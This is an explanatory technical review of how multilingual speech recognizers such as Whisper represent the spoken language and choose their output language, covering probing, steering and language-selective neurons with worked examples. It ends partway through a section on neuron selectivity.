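# How multilingual speech recognizers represent the spoken language and choose the language they write in

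## How a multilingual recognizer is told, or decides, which language to write

A multilingual speech recognizer is a single model that turns speech in many languages into text. It usually writes in the language being spoken. The written language differs from the spoken one when the user asks for a translation, or when the model makes a mistake, such as writing German speech down in Dutch. Older systems often used a separate component to identify the spoken language, a task known as language identification. Recent models do everything in one network, so researchers can look for where the network represents its language estimate and trace how that estimate affects the text.

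Much of the evidence comes from Whisper, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2022.

### From sound to frames

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recognizer built as a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its encoder turns audio into a sequence of vectors, one per short frame of sound. Its decoder writes the output one token at a time. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker.

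Software cuts the recording into 30-second segments and converts each into a log-mel spectrogram, which the encoder takes as input instead of the raw waveform. The spectrogram is a grid that gives the strength of the sound, on a logarithmic scale, in each of 80 frequency bands spaced roughly to match how people hear pitch. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so a full segment has 3,000 columns. The later large-v3 version uses 128 bands, according to *Whisper-AuT* (2026).

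Two convolution layers then blend neighbouring columns. The second moves two columns at a time, which halves the length. Palmeira Ferraz (2023), in *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, reports that this produces 1,500 vectors per segment, one for every 20 milliseconds. In the Large models, each vector has 1,280 coordinates and passes through 32 layers. Small has 768 coordinates and 12 layers, and Tiny has 384 coordinates and 4 layers, so a layer number means little without the name of the model.

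At each layer, every frame's vector takes in information from the other frames. Language identification depends on this because a single 20-millisecond frame is rarely enough to tell German from Dutch. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) makes the same point about speech models generally, noting that a single frame carries little information about which language is being spoken and that the model has to estimate the language from context.

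The decoder has the same number of layers and the same width as the encoder. At each step, it uses the tokens already written and the encoder's 1,500 output vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. These vectors stay fixed while the decoder writes the text for a segment.

### The opening tokens

The decoder's sequence begins with special tokens in a fixed order. The first is a start marker. The second is one of 99 language tokens, one per language, or a no-speech token if the segment contains no speech. The third specifies the task, either transcription or translation into English. If the user wants plain text, a fourth token switches timestamps off. The text follows, and an end marker closes it. In training, Radford and colleagues sometimes put the preceding stretch of transcript before the start marker so that the decoder could use earlier context.

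The language token identifies the language of the speech. The text is in the same language for transcription but should be English for translation, whatever the token. A user can supply the language token or let the decoder predict it. Yanuka and colleagues call the language the decoder outputs there the "picked language". One token covers the whole segment, even if the speaker changes language halfway through. The user normally supplies the task token, but Whisper also learned to predict it because the training loss covered every token except the earlier transcript text.

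All of these tokens go to the decoder, and the encoder receives neither the language token nor the task token. The encoder's vectors for a given clip are therefore identical whichever language token is used, and whether the user wants German text or an English translation. Any language information in those vectors came from the sound, not from a label attached to that clip. If a researcher edits the vectors and the output changes from a transcript to a translation, the task token is still the same, so the edit can have changed the task only through the vectors' effect on the decoder.

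### Two choices in one formula

Like any model that writes token by token, Whisper assigns a probability to a whole output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the audio and the tokens before it. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives the general form, with x for the audio and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

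Since the language token comes first and the user sets the task, the product splits into two choices:

P(language, text | audio, task) = P(language | audio) × P(text | audio, language, task)

The task is missing from the first factor because the decoder writes the language token before the task token enters the sequence. (The formula leaves out the timestamp setting and any earlier transcript text. Earlier text, where present, would enter both factors.)

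In this example clip, a German speaker says "Das Wetter ist heute schön", and the task is set to transcription. The probabilities are invented.

| Language token | Probability of the token | Probability of the correct German sentence, given the token | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Dutch | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| All others | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

In ordinary use, Whisper picks the most likely language token, German, and everything it writes afterward depends on that choice. It does not weigh the rows against each other, so the correct sentence has a probability of 0.80. Asking for a translation instead would leave the first column of probabilities unchanged, but the second would apply to an English sentence such as "The weather is lovely today".

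Suppose a researcher edits the encoder's vectors, and German falls to 0.30 while Dutch rises to 0.65. Whisper picks Dutch, and the probability of the correct sentence drops to 0.10 even if nothing in the third column has changed. To check whether anything there has changed, the researcher can supply the German token by hand, which removes the effect of the first factor. If the sentence returns to 0.80, the edit affected only the choice of language; if it reaches only 0.40, the edit also damaged the step from audio to text. A weaker edit that lowers German from 0.90 to 0.55 would leave the chosen language, and perhaps the whole transcript, unchanged. Because an edit can change token probabilities without changing the transcript, it is worth having both.

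Yanuka and colleagues measured the first factor by running large-v3 on unedited speech in 14 languages, with one language per recording. The token for the true language received an average probability of 0.963, so the choice of language token is seldom in doubt on recordings like these.

### What Whisper's training data paired together

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. Of these, 117,000 hours pair speech in 96 languages other than English with text in the same language, and another 125,000 hours pair non-English speech with English text. Palmeira Ferraz puts the two portions at 17.2% and 18.4% of the total. That leaves about 438,000 hours of English speech with English text.

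English was the target language in roughly 83% of the training hours. For speech in other languages, the data nominally held slightly more hours paired with English text than with text in the language spoken. In both cases the decoder received non-English speech and the token for that language, and the task token marked whether the text that followed was in English or in the spoken language.

The split came from an automatic filter. One model detected the language of the audio, and another detected the language of the transcript. When the two languages differed, Radford and colleagues kept the pair as a translation example if the transcript was in English and discarded it otherwise. The training data was therefore designed to contain no examples of German speech written as French, and none in which the language token contradicts the audio. How Whisper behaves when given the wrong token has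 to be determined by experiment.

The language tokens in the training data were also assigned automatically, by the audio detector, which made mistakes. Radford and colleagues give the example of Welsh. The data seemed to contain 9,000 hours of translation from Welsh, more than from French, Spanish or Russian, but most of it turned out to be English speech with English captions, where the detector had mistaken the speech for Welsh. For thousands of hours, then, the decoder learned to follow English audio with the Welsh token, the translation token and an English transcript. Whisper's translation from real Welsh was correspondingly poor. Such errors are also the reason for the "on paper" above, since some of the 125,000 hours of translation contain no foreign speech.

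The paper's accuracy figures for language identification describe early Whisper models. On Fleurs, a collection of read sentences in 102 languages, Whisper identified the right language for 64.5% of recordings, against 77.7% for the best earlier system trained for language identification. Whisper had no training data for 20 of those languages, which capped its score at about 80%. On the other 82, the best Whisper model of 2022 reached 80.3%. The 0.963 for large-v3 does not measure progress since then, because it covers only 14 languages and is an average probability rather than the share of recordings identified correctly.

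### Four other models

Meta's SeamlessM4T v2 recognizes and translates both speech and text. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models* (Nakai, Suresh and Demberg, 2026) describes it as a speech encoder and a text encoder that feed a shared text decoder. All three parts have 24 layers. In the paper's experiments, the task determines the output language, which is English for every translation and the speaker's own language for recognition.

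Qwen2-Audio joins an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) lists its parts as a Whisper large-v3 encoder and Qwen-7B, with 8.2 billion parameters in all. Its predecessor, described in *Qwen-Audio* (2023), predicts the next token from the encoder's output and the text so far, as Whisper does. Qwen2-Audio replaces its predecessor's tags with instructions in ordinary language, according to the *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024). The user can name the language in the instruction or leave the model to infer it.

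The remaining two are phone recognizers, which write the sounds of speech in phonetic symbols. They are useful here because a phonetic transcript shows a language's influence on each sound, which ordinary spelling would hide. *POWSM* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) copies Whisper's layout on a smaller scale, with nine encoder layers, nine decoder layers and about 17,000 hours of training speech. Its decoder also starts with a language token and a task token, and it can write ordinary text as well as phones. When the model is used, it can predict the language token itself, or the user can enter a token for "unknown", as Yanuka and colleagues do throughout.

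Li and colleagues also trained POWSM's encoder to predict phones directly, frame by frame, using a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). A transcript from this CTC output never passes through the decoder, so no language token can affect it.

PhoneticXeus has only that kind of output. In *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition*, Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) started from XEUS, an encoder pretrained on unlabelled speech in some 4,000 languages. They trained it further on the same 17,000 hours that POWSM uses, with a version of CTC in which intermediate layers also predict phones provisionally and pass the predictions to the layers above. PhoneticXeus has no language token, and Yanuka and colleagues report that it receives no language information in training. Any language estimate inside the model must therefore have formed because it helped with another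 task, such as predicting phones.

### Reading a model and changing it

At any layer, the state of one frame or one token is a list of numbers, the activation vector h. A neuron, as Nakai and colleagues define it, is a single coordinate of such a vector, say number 417 of 1,280. A direction is a fixed weighting of all the coordinates, written as a vector v of length 1, and the strength of h along it is the dot product h·v. Each neuron is itself a direction, one with all its weight on a single coordinate. Most directions spread over many neurons, and a language can therefore be plain to see along a direction while no single neuron shows it clearly. (Sparse autoencoders learn a large dictionary of such directions from data.)

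A probe is a simple classifier trained on activation vectors to test what information can be read from them. Yanuka and colleagues' probe takes the vector of one frame, computes a weighted sum of its coordinates for each of 16 languages, and turns the sums into 16 probabilities. The probe's answer is based on the average of these probabilities over all the frames of a clip. They trained the probe on 16,000 recordings and tested it on speakers who were not in those recordings, because a probe that had learned to recognize voices could otherwise appear to recognize languages.

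Ablation and steering change the vectors while the model runs. Suppose that German clips average 2.0 along some direction v, that Dutch clips average −1.5, and that all languages together average 0.2 (invented numbers again). Ablation removes the information by setting the strength to 0.2 for every clip, or simply to zero. Steering toward Dutch sets it to −1.5. One formula covers both:

new h = h + (target − h·v) × v

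Components orthogonal to v do not change. Nakai and colleagues do the equivalent with neurons by replacing the values of a chosen set with medians from their recorded activity.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, for two reasons. First, the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the language. If all the Welsh recordings came from one radio station, for example, a probe could score well on Welsh by detecting the station's microphone. Second, the model may encode the language without using that information. The researcher's probe and the model's next layer have separate weights, so the next layer may not use the direction that the probe relies on. In that case, deleting the direction would not change the output, even if the probe were right every time.

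Even when a model uses its language estimate, a probe can identify the language from only some of the directions that affect the output. In POWSM and PhoneticXeus, Yanuka and colleagues isolated 15 directions along which the average vectors of 16 languages differ. A probe limited to the leading 7 gave the correct language a score of at least 0.94, but steering through 8 produced only 72% of the effect of steering through all 15.

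Interventions can mislead too. An ablation may have no effect because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. An edit may change the output language simply because it damaged the vectors. To check for this, Yanuka and colleagues repeat their edits with shifts of the same size in random directions. They also steer toward a third language to see whether the second still appears in the output. Nakai and colleagues compare their language-selective neurons with random neurons and with neurons that barely separate the languages.

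In ordinary transcription, the speech and the text are in the same language in every example, so a neuron that tracks the language of one also tracks the language of the other. A probe cannot distinguish the two, whichever direction it uses. Translation into English separates them because the language of the speech varies while the text is always English. Any neuron or direction that still distinguishes German from Japanese must be tracking the input.

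## Where in the encoder the spoken language becomes readable

Researchers find where in the encoder the spoken language becomes readable by training a separate probe on each layer's vectors and comparing the scores. If a later layer scores higher, the encoder has put the language into a form that a weighted sum of coordinates can pick out more easily. The later layer doesn't have more information about the audio than earlier ones, because all of that information came from the spectrogram and the layers can only rearrange it or lose some.

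### How to probe a layer

The researcher runs labelled recordings through the recognizer without changing its weights and stores the vectors from one layer. Whisper produces 1,500 vectors for a 30-second segment, which the probe must reduce to one answer. A common method is to average the vectors over time and train the classifier on the average. Yanuka and colleagues instead classify single frames and average the resulting probabilities. An average over a whole recording can reveal the language through the mix of sounds in it, even if no single vector does. A frame probe classifies one vector at a time, although that vector already includes some context.

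For a frame with activation vector h, the probe's probability for language L is

P(L | h) = exp(w_L·h + b_L) / Σ_M exp(w_M·h + b_M)

where the sum runs over all the languages M that the probe can choose from. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b of each language until the right language gets a high probability on the training frames. With 16 languages and the 1,280 coordinates of Whisper large-v3, that makes 20,496 numbers to learn. Yanuka and colleagues had up to 160,000 frames to learn them from, drawn from crowd-sourced sentences, audiobooks and Fleurs. They took at most ten frames from a recording and at most two from any one phoneme (a unit of sound that distinguishes words), so that long clips and common vowels would not dominate. They also set all the audio to the same loudness, which removes one easy clue to where a recording came from.

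A probe that guesses at random among 16 languages is right 6.25% of the time. On an unbalanced test set, a probe could beat that by always predicting the most common language. Computing accuracy for each language and then averaging, as Yanuka and colleagues do, prevents this. They also report a probe score, which is the average probability the probe gives to the true language. Accuracy and probe score can differ a lot. If a probe always gives the true language a probability of 0.4 and every other language less, its accuracy is 100% but its probe score is only 0.4.

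### Voices and microphones

A probe trained to identify languages may instead be recognizing speakers from its training data, and this is most likely in the early layers. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that a linear probe identified the speaker 99.7% of the time at layer 6 but only 1.6% of the time at layer 24 (chance was 0.2%). That model feeds audio straight into a language model, so its layer numbers do not apply to Whisper. However, *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) also found speakers easiest to identify in the early layers of wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that learns from unlabelled audio. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026), which probes Whisper among other encoders, split some corpora at random because they lacked speaker labels, and warns that this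 may have inflated accuracy in the early layers.

Disguising voices may not remove speaker bias from an encoder's features. A change in how the data were split revealed this bias in *Enhancing and Exploring Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection with W2V-BERT-2.0* (2025), even though the training audio had been altered to hide who was speaking. Yanuka and colleagues used 2,389 speakers for training and 1,112 others for testing. Fleurs has no speaker labels, so for that dataset they relied on its official test split, which uses different speakers.

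A probe tested on new speakers could still identify a language by clues from the recording equipment, such as the Welsh radio station's microphone. Yanuka and colleagues therefore trained further probes without one corpus of a language and tested them on that corpus, so the probes had to recognize the language in recordings from an unfamiliar source.

Bilingual speakers would allow a stricter test, because a probe cannot infer the language from a voice that occurs in both. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) used interviews with ten people who spoke both English and Cantonese, but it studied speaker recognition rather than language recognition. A classifier trained to recognize the speakers in one language did better when tested in that language than in the other. So the features that identify a voice depend partly on the language, and a language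 probe may well depend partly on the voice. Training a language probe on some bilinguals and testing it on others would show how much.

### Scores by layer in three recognizers

In POWSM and PhoneticXeus, probe accuracy levels off by the middle of the network. Yanuka and colleagues found the highest scores near the end of both encoders, at layer 8 of POWSM and layer 17 of PhoneticXeus, but scores one or two layers away were nearly the same. The peak is therefore a convenient place to take a reading, not a stage at which the model selects a language. Language-selective neurons don't have to be concentrated there either, since a probe can add up weak evidence from a thousand coordinates.

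Leaving out the language's corpus lowered accuracy by 0.011 in POWSM and 0.066 in PhoneticXeus. Recording conditions therefore contribute to accuracy, about six times as much in PhoneticXeus, but most of the accuracy remains. The same control lowered accuracy by 0.129 in CosyVoice3, a model that generates speech, so it can detect when a probe relies on its training corpora. The PhoneticXeus result is more informative than the POWSM result because PhoneticXeus had no language labels, yet a linear probe can still read the language from the model's vectors when both the speaker and the recording are unfamiliar.

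A probe for the true language scored 0.99 at layer 22 of 32 in Whisper large-v3's encoder. The test speakers were new to the probe, but their recordings came from the same corpora as its training data. If Whisper behaves like PhoneticXeus, recording conditions could account for a few hundredths of that score. Whisper's language tokens are accurate enough to leave little doubt that the language is present by the end of the encoder, but it is unclear how early a probe could detect it without relying on recording conditions.

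### Encoders that learned without transcripts

PhoneticXeus began as a self-supervised encoder, which learns from unlabelled audio by predicting hidden stretches of it. Such encoders were known to be good at language identification before anyone had looked closely at their layers. In *Improved Language Identification Through Cross-Lingual Self-Supervised Learning*, Tjandra, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) started from wav2vec 2.0 models and reached over 89.2% accuracy on 26 languages with ten minutes of labelled speech per language. Models pretrained on many languages did better than those pretrained only on English.

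*Accidental Learners* (Bartley, Jia et al., 2022) compared the layers of a multilingual Conformer, a Transformer with added convolutions. The lower layers were best for telling languages apart. Their vectors also worked for languages and acoustic conditions new to the encoder, without further training.

That seems to conflict with POWSM and PhoneticXeus, where the score stays high through the last layer, but the training objective may explain the difference. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026), in *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, measured how well a linear map could recover a sentence's meaning from each layer. In models of the wav2vec 2.0 type, including Meta's MMS and OmniASR, the score peaked fairly early and then fell as the last layers returned to encoding the input sound. In the OmniASR family, the peak moved only from layer 14 to layer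 28 as the encoder grew from 24 layers to 128. Further training on transcripts moved the peak deeper and kept the later layers useful. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier measured sentence meaning, not which language was spoken, so this is only a plausible account of the language scores. Running the same language probe on XEUS (before phone training) and PhoneticXeus (after it) would test it directly.

Current language identifiers often combine the encoder's layers instead of choosing one. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) describes one that keeps the 24 layers of w2v-BERT 2.0 frozen and learns how much of each layer to use for each of the 1,024 coordinates. One coordinate may come mostly from layer 6 and the next mostly from layer 15. Several further trained layers then predict the language from this mixture. Because so much is trained on top of the encoder,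 a correct prediction does not show that a linear probe would also have identified the language.

The identifier in *Neighbors and relatives* (2025) is simpler. It averages the frame vectors of XLS-R, a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 128 languages, and adds a small classifier. But the identifier's developers also retrained XLS-R on 6,600 hours of YouTube speech labelled with 107 languages, so the system shows how well XLS-R can separate languages after training on that task, rather than after pretraining alone.

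### What translations have in common

Whisper also learned to translate both German and Chinese speech into English text. This training could favor similar representations for the two languages, so a good language score doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder represents them separately.

Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025), in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, tested this by retrieval. They took a spoken sentence in one language and searched a set of recordings in another for the most similar one, counting a hit if it was the translation. To score the similarity of two recordings, they matched each frame of one with the frame of the other that gave the largest dot product, regardless of its position, and averaged these dot products. They then did the same in the other direction and combined the two averages. The retrieval needs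 no additional training, so a hit depends only on how the encoder has arranged its vectors.

Earlier work had reached up to 80% accuracy with Whisper on pairs such as English and French. Some of the correct matches were probably easy because the sentences shared words that sound alike in almost any language, such as "boda-boda" and "Goma". Shim and colleagues therefore paired English, French and German with Mandarin and Japanese. They removed sentences with proper names and Japanese sentences containing the script used for loanwords, and proficient speakers checked the rest. This reduced the 427 sentences per pair to between 67 and 108, where a random guess would be right about 1% of the time.

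After filtering, retrieval accuracy was lower than in an unfiltered sample of the same size, so shared sounds had been helping. But it stayed far above chance in the final layers of Whisper large-v2. Shared meaning explains this better than other cues that may have survived the filter, such as sentence length (long sentences tend to have long translations). A cue like that would be available from the first layer on, but the remaining retrieval was strongest near the end of the encoder.

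Much of this seems to come from translation training. Shim and colleagues repeated the test on two small models from OWSM, an open project that follows Whisper's design. One was trained to translate and the other only to transcribe. The translating model did better, especially in its last layers. The transcription-only model still found some translations, mainly when the correct clip only had to be among the ten most similar.

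If the last layers are specialized for meaning in familiar languages, they might make an unfamiliar one harder to transcribe. Shim and colleagues tried an early exit, in which the decoder receives the vectors of an earlier encoder layer instead of the final one. For each of seven languages that they treat as unseen by Whisper, they chose the best layer between 24 and 32 on one set of recordings and tested it on another. Errors are per 100 characters and can exceed 100 when the model writes too much.

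| Language | Errors, final layer | Errors, chosen layer | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz | 138.2 | 100.5 | 24 |
| Irish | 85.5 | 79.2 | 31 |
| Javanese | 41.3 | 36.1 | 29 |
| Cebuano | 19.2 | 17.6 | 29 |
| Kabuverdianu | 35.1 | 34.4 | 29 |
| Sorani Kurdish | 57.2 | 57.2 | 32 |
| Asturian | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32 |

The Kyrgyz gain is the largest but the least useful, because the transcript is unusable with either layer. The Javanese result is more informative. Whisper wrote many Indonesian words when it used the final layer, but stayed closer to the Javanese sounds when it used layer 29. The last three layers apparently helped turn unfamiliar speech into the words of a related language. Shim and colleagues did not measure the language estimate in those layers, so the experiment does not show whether the estimate had changed or only the content around it.

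### How one vector can carry both

A vector can identify its language perfectly and still match its translation. Suppose that one coordinate stands for the language and two for the topic (real encoders spread these over many coordinates, and the numbers are invented):

| Clip | Language | Weather | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, about the weather | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| German, about trains | 3 | 0 | 1 |
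| Dutch, about the weather | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Dutch, about trains | −3 | 0 | 1 |

A probe can identify the language without error from the sign of the first coordinate alone. We can also use the dot product to search the Dutch clips for the translation of the German weather clip. The Dutch weather clip scores −9 + 1 = −8 and the Dutch train clip scores −9 + 0 = −9, so the search returns the correct clip. The language coordinate adds −9 to both scores, so it doesn't affect their order. Retrieval of the kind that Shim and colleagues used can therefore succeed even when the encoder keeps all the language information.

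If the search also includes the German train clip, that clip scores 9 and beats the translation by a wide margin, because the language coordinate now dominates the score. Per-language centering solves this by subtracting each language's average vector from all the vectors in that language. The German average is (3, 0.5, 0.5) and the Dutch average is (−3, 0.5, 0.5). After the subtraction, both weather clips become (0, 0.5, −0.5) and both train clips become (0, −0.5, 0.5), so the translation is again the best match.

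Real vectors are not this tidy, but the principle has some support. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* found that the directions for phones, tones and speakers in wav2vec 2.0 were largely orthogonal, so a change along one barely affects the others. A language score therefore cannot also measure how much languages share. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026), a study of Whisper's decoder, takes low language-identification accuracy as a sign of more language-neutral vectors. High accuracy, however, does not imply that the languages share little, as the German and Dutch clips show.

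Krahn and Fosler-Lussier used centering on real encoders. Their probe averages the frames of a clip and maps the average linearly into the space of a text encoder that places translations close together. They tested whether the probe could pick the right English sentence out of the 350 in the Fleurs test set, so chance is about 0.3%. For each of 39 languages other than English, they compared a probe trained on that language with one trained on all the others. The second probe, called leave-one-language-out, can succeed only if the encoder represents meaning similarly across languages.

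Encoders differed sharply in how well a probe worked on a language left out of its training. For the largest OmniASR model without transcript training, the probe trained without the test language averaged 33% accuracy, slightly more than the 30% for probes trained on it. The first probe had far more training data, which can make up for a less exact fit. For XEUS, accuracy was 33% for probes trained on the test language and 15% for the probe trained without it. The OmniASR version with transcript training and a language-model decoder scored much higher on both, but accuracy still dropped widely, from 82% to 57%.

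Subtracting each language's average vector (centering) closed the gap in w2v-BERT 2.0 and MMS, so the languages differed mainly by a constant offset, as in the example. In the models trained on transcripts, centering recovered most of the loss. It changed little in XEUS, where "weather" may lie along one direction in German and another in Korean, and giving the two languages' vectors the same centre does not line up those directions.

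Centering is not informative on the Bible recordings in the same study. Each language has a single reader, so subtracting the language's average vector also removes the average of that voice and recording setup. WavLM Base+, which was trained only on English speech, reached 48% on these recordings with probes trained on each language, compared with 13% on Fleurs. It is unlikely that the model captures the meaning of Bible verses better than that of the encyclopedia sentences in Fleurs, since a single familiar voice makes it much easier to match sounds to sentences. A language probe trained on such a corpus would be almost meaningless, because it could tell the languages apart by their readers.

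### What the probe may be reading

Languages differ in their sounds, rhythm, intonation and words even when voices and microphones are controlled for. A French "r" alone rules out most other languages. Testing on held-out speakers and corpora cannot separate the effects of these four differences, because new speakers of French use the same sounds, rhythm and words as those in the training data.

Sound inventory, rhythm and vocabulary would each need a separate test. To find out how much the probe depends on the sound inventory, a researcher could restrict it to phonemes that both languages have, such as the "t" in English and French. Flattening the pitch and evening out the durations would remove most of the rhythm. Made-up words that follow a language's sound patterns would remove only the vocabulary. The two-frame limit in Yanuka and colleagues' probe reduces the influence of the sound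 inventory only slightly, since it stops the probe from relying on one very frequent vowel but still lets a rare and distinctive sound count. Their probe must also be using context, because its score for an unchanged stretch of speech falls when the rest of the recording is in another language.

The answer also depends on the method. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared Whisper large-v2's encoder vectors for different speaking styles, using a standard measure of overall similarity on which 1 means the same arrangement. The scores were between 0.92 and 1.00 at every layer. A linear probe on the same encoder still identified the style, out of seven, 51% of the time at the first layer and 83% at the last. Style made up little of the total variation, so the similarity scores stayed high, but a probe could be trained to use just that part.

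A similar effect may explain conflicting results for text models. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) identified the language of a sentence from its nearest neighbours in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across about 200 languages, the score (an average of precision and recall) fell from 84% in the first layer to 55% in the middle and recovered to 72% in the last. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) trained a classifier on Llama 3.2 1B, also with 200 languages, and got 88% in both the middle and final layers. The comparison is loose because the models differ. But nearest neighbours depend on whatever contributes most to the distance between two vectors, and in a middle layer that could be the sentence's topic rather than its language.

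*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) removed that doubt by applying different methods to the same vectors in up to 12 text models. One method represents each language as a cloud of vectors and checks which cloud a new vector falls into. Another sends the vector straight to the model's output layer and checks which language the resulting words belong to. In the third quarter of Llama 3.1's layers, the first method favoured the language of the task, while the second still gave a large share to English. Both results can be correct, because a vector can lie among the French ones and still make English words the most likely output. There is no independent record of the model's "true" internal language to check either method against.

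Whisper allows the same comparison. The 0.99 at layer 22 is a result of the first type, since it depends on where the vectors lie. Early exit gives a result of the second type, since the decoder reads the encoder's output. Feeding the decoder the output of each encoder layer in turn and recording the probability of the correct language token would show whether the decoder can use the language information as early as a probe can detect it.

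## Single neurons that respond to one language

To find neurons that respond to a particular language, researchers score each neuron separately on clips in known languages, because a high probe score does not show whether any such neuron exists. Two common scores are average precision (AP) and language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which can rank the same neuron very differently.

### Average precision

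AP measures how well one neuron's activity separates clips in a chosen language from all other clips. The researcher reduces the neuron's activity on each clip to one number, usually the mean over all frames, and sorts the clips from highest to lowest. With German as the chosen language,

AP = (1/P) × Σ_k rel(k) × precision(k)

where P is the number of German clips, rel(k) is 1 if the clip at position k is German and 0 if it is not, and precision(k) is the share of German clips among the first k.

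Suppose six clips come out in the order German, German, other, German, other, other. The German clips are at positions 1, 2 and 4, where the precision is 1, 1 and 3/4. The AP is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. A perfect order would give 1, and the worst order, with all three German clips at the end, would give (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3 = 0.38. A very low AP is also informative, because it means the neuron is less active for German than for anything else.

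In a large test set, a neuron unrelated to language gets a score close to the fraction of clips in the chosen language, which is 0.2 for five languages with equal numbers of clips. If a neuron's activation rises equally for German and French, and for no other language, clips in those two languages rank at the top in mixed order, and the neuron scores about 0.5 for each. This is far above chance, so a ranking of neurons by their German scores can include some that do not distinguish German from French.

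### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed LAPE for text models. For each language L they measure the activation rate p_L, which is how often the neuron's value is above zero. They divide the rates by their sum, so that the results q_L add up to 1, and compute the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −Σ_L q_L × ln q_L

The entropy is low when a few languages account for most of the activity. These invented neurons show how the score behaves for three languages:

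| Rate for German | Rate for French | Rate for Dutch | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.64 |

Equal rates give the highest possible score, ln 3 = 1.10, whether the neuron is active often or rarely. The last neuron is almost never active, yet it scores the same as the first. Tang and colleagues therefore use a second filter. They take the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and count one as specific to a language only if its rate for that language is above the 95th percentile of all rates in the model. In the largest version of Meta's LLaMA-2, that threshold was 0.515.

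The third neuron, which is equally active for German and French, could pass both filters. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that under LAPE, a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its score is low.

A neuron that is always above zero but stronger for German gets the worst possible LAPE, because its activation rate is 1 for every language, but its AP for German could be a perfect 1. LAPE therefore suits neurons that are mostly off, while AP works for any coordinate.

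### How many neurons language identification needs

Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2021), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, made an early count of language-related neurons in speech models. They studied four networks, none of which is a multilingual recognizer. Two are convolutional networks, one trained to tell Arabic dialects apart and the other to recognize individual English speakers. The other two are Transformers trained to reconstruct hidden stretches of English audiobooks.

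For each recording, the researchers averaged every neuron's activity over time and joined the averages from all layers into one long vector. They trained a linear probe to identify which of seven languages the recording was in from this vector. They then ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights and retrained the probe on the top 1%, 5%, 10% and so on, until its accuracy was within about one percentage point of its accuracy with the whole network. For comparison, they also retrained it on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Always guessing the most common language would have been right 15% of the time.

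| Network | Neurons | Accuracy, all neurons | Share needed | Accuracy, top neurons | Accuracy, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, dialects | 11,100 | 86.0% | 20% | 85.3% | 82.5% |
| Convolutional, speakers | 11,100 | 76.0% | 10% | 79.0% | 70.0% |
| Transformer, 3 layers | 2,304 | 57.4% | 75% | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 9,216 | 76.2% | 50% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

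Even the smallest of these sets contains more than 1,000 neurons, so language identification here does not come down to a handful of specialists. The random sets are more telling still. In the dialect network, 2,220 neurons picked blindly lost only about three points against the 2,220 best. Much of the language information there exists in many copies. (The Transformers' random sets prove less, because half or three-quarters of a network is bound to contain most of what the whole contains.)

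Most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers. The last two layers of the dialect network contain 19% of its neurons but 67% of the selected ones, and the first layer contains none of the selected ones. In the larger Transformer, 56% of the selected neurons were in the last four of the 12 layers. In the smaller one, they were spread about equally across the three layers, which was almost unavoidable because 75% of all neurons were selected.

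Chowdhury and colleagues also checked the ranking by setting 80% of the probe's inputs to zero without retraining the probe. In the dialect network, accuracy was 65% with the top fifth of the neurons, 59% with a random fifth and 16% with the bottom fifth. The bottom neurons may still carry language information, because the probe had given them tiny weights and so could not use whatever they contained. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses these neurons for its own task, because it changed only the probe's inputs and left the network running as before.

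### Where the most selective neurons are in a recognizer

A neuron's place in Chowdhury and colleagues' ranking depends on the other neurons, because a probe gains little from a neuron that duplicates one it already uses. AP instead scores each neuron separately. Nakai and colleagues used AP to rank neurons in SeamlessM4T v2 while the model translated German, Spanish, French, Mandarin and Japanese into English, so that the ranking would reflect the input language. They call the top 1,000 neurons for each language its language-representation neurons.

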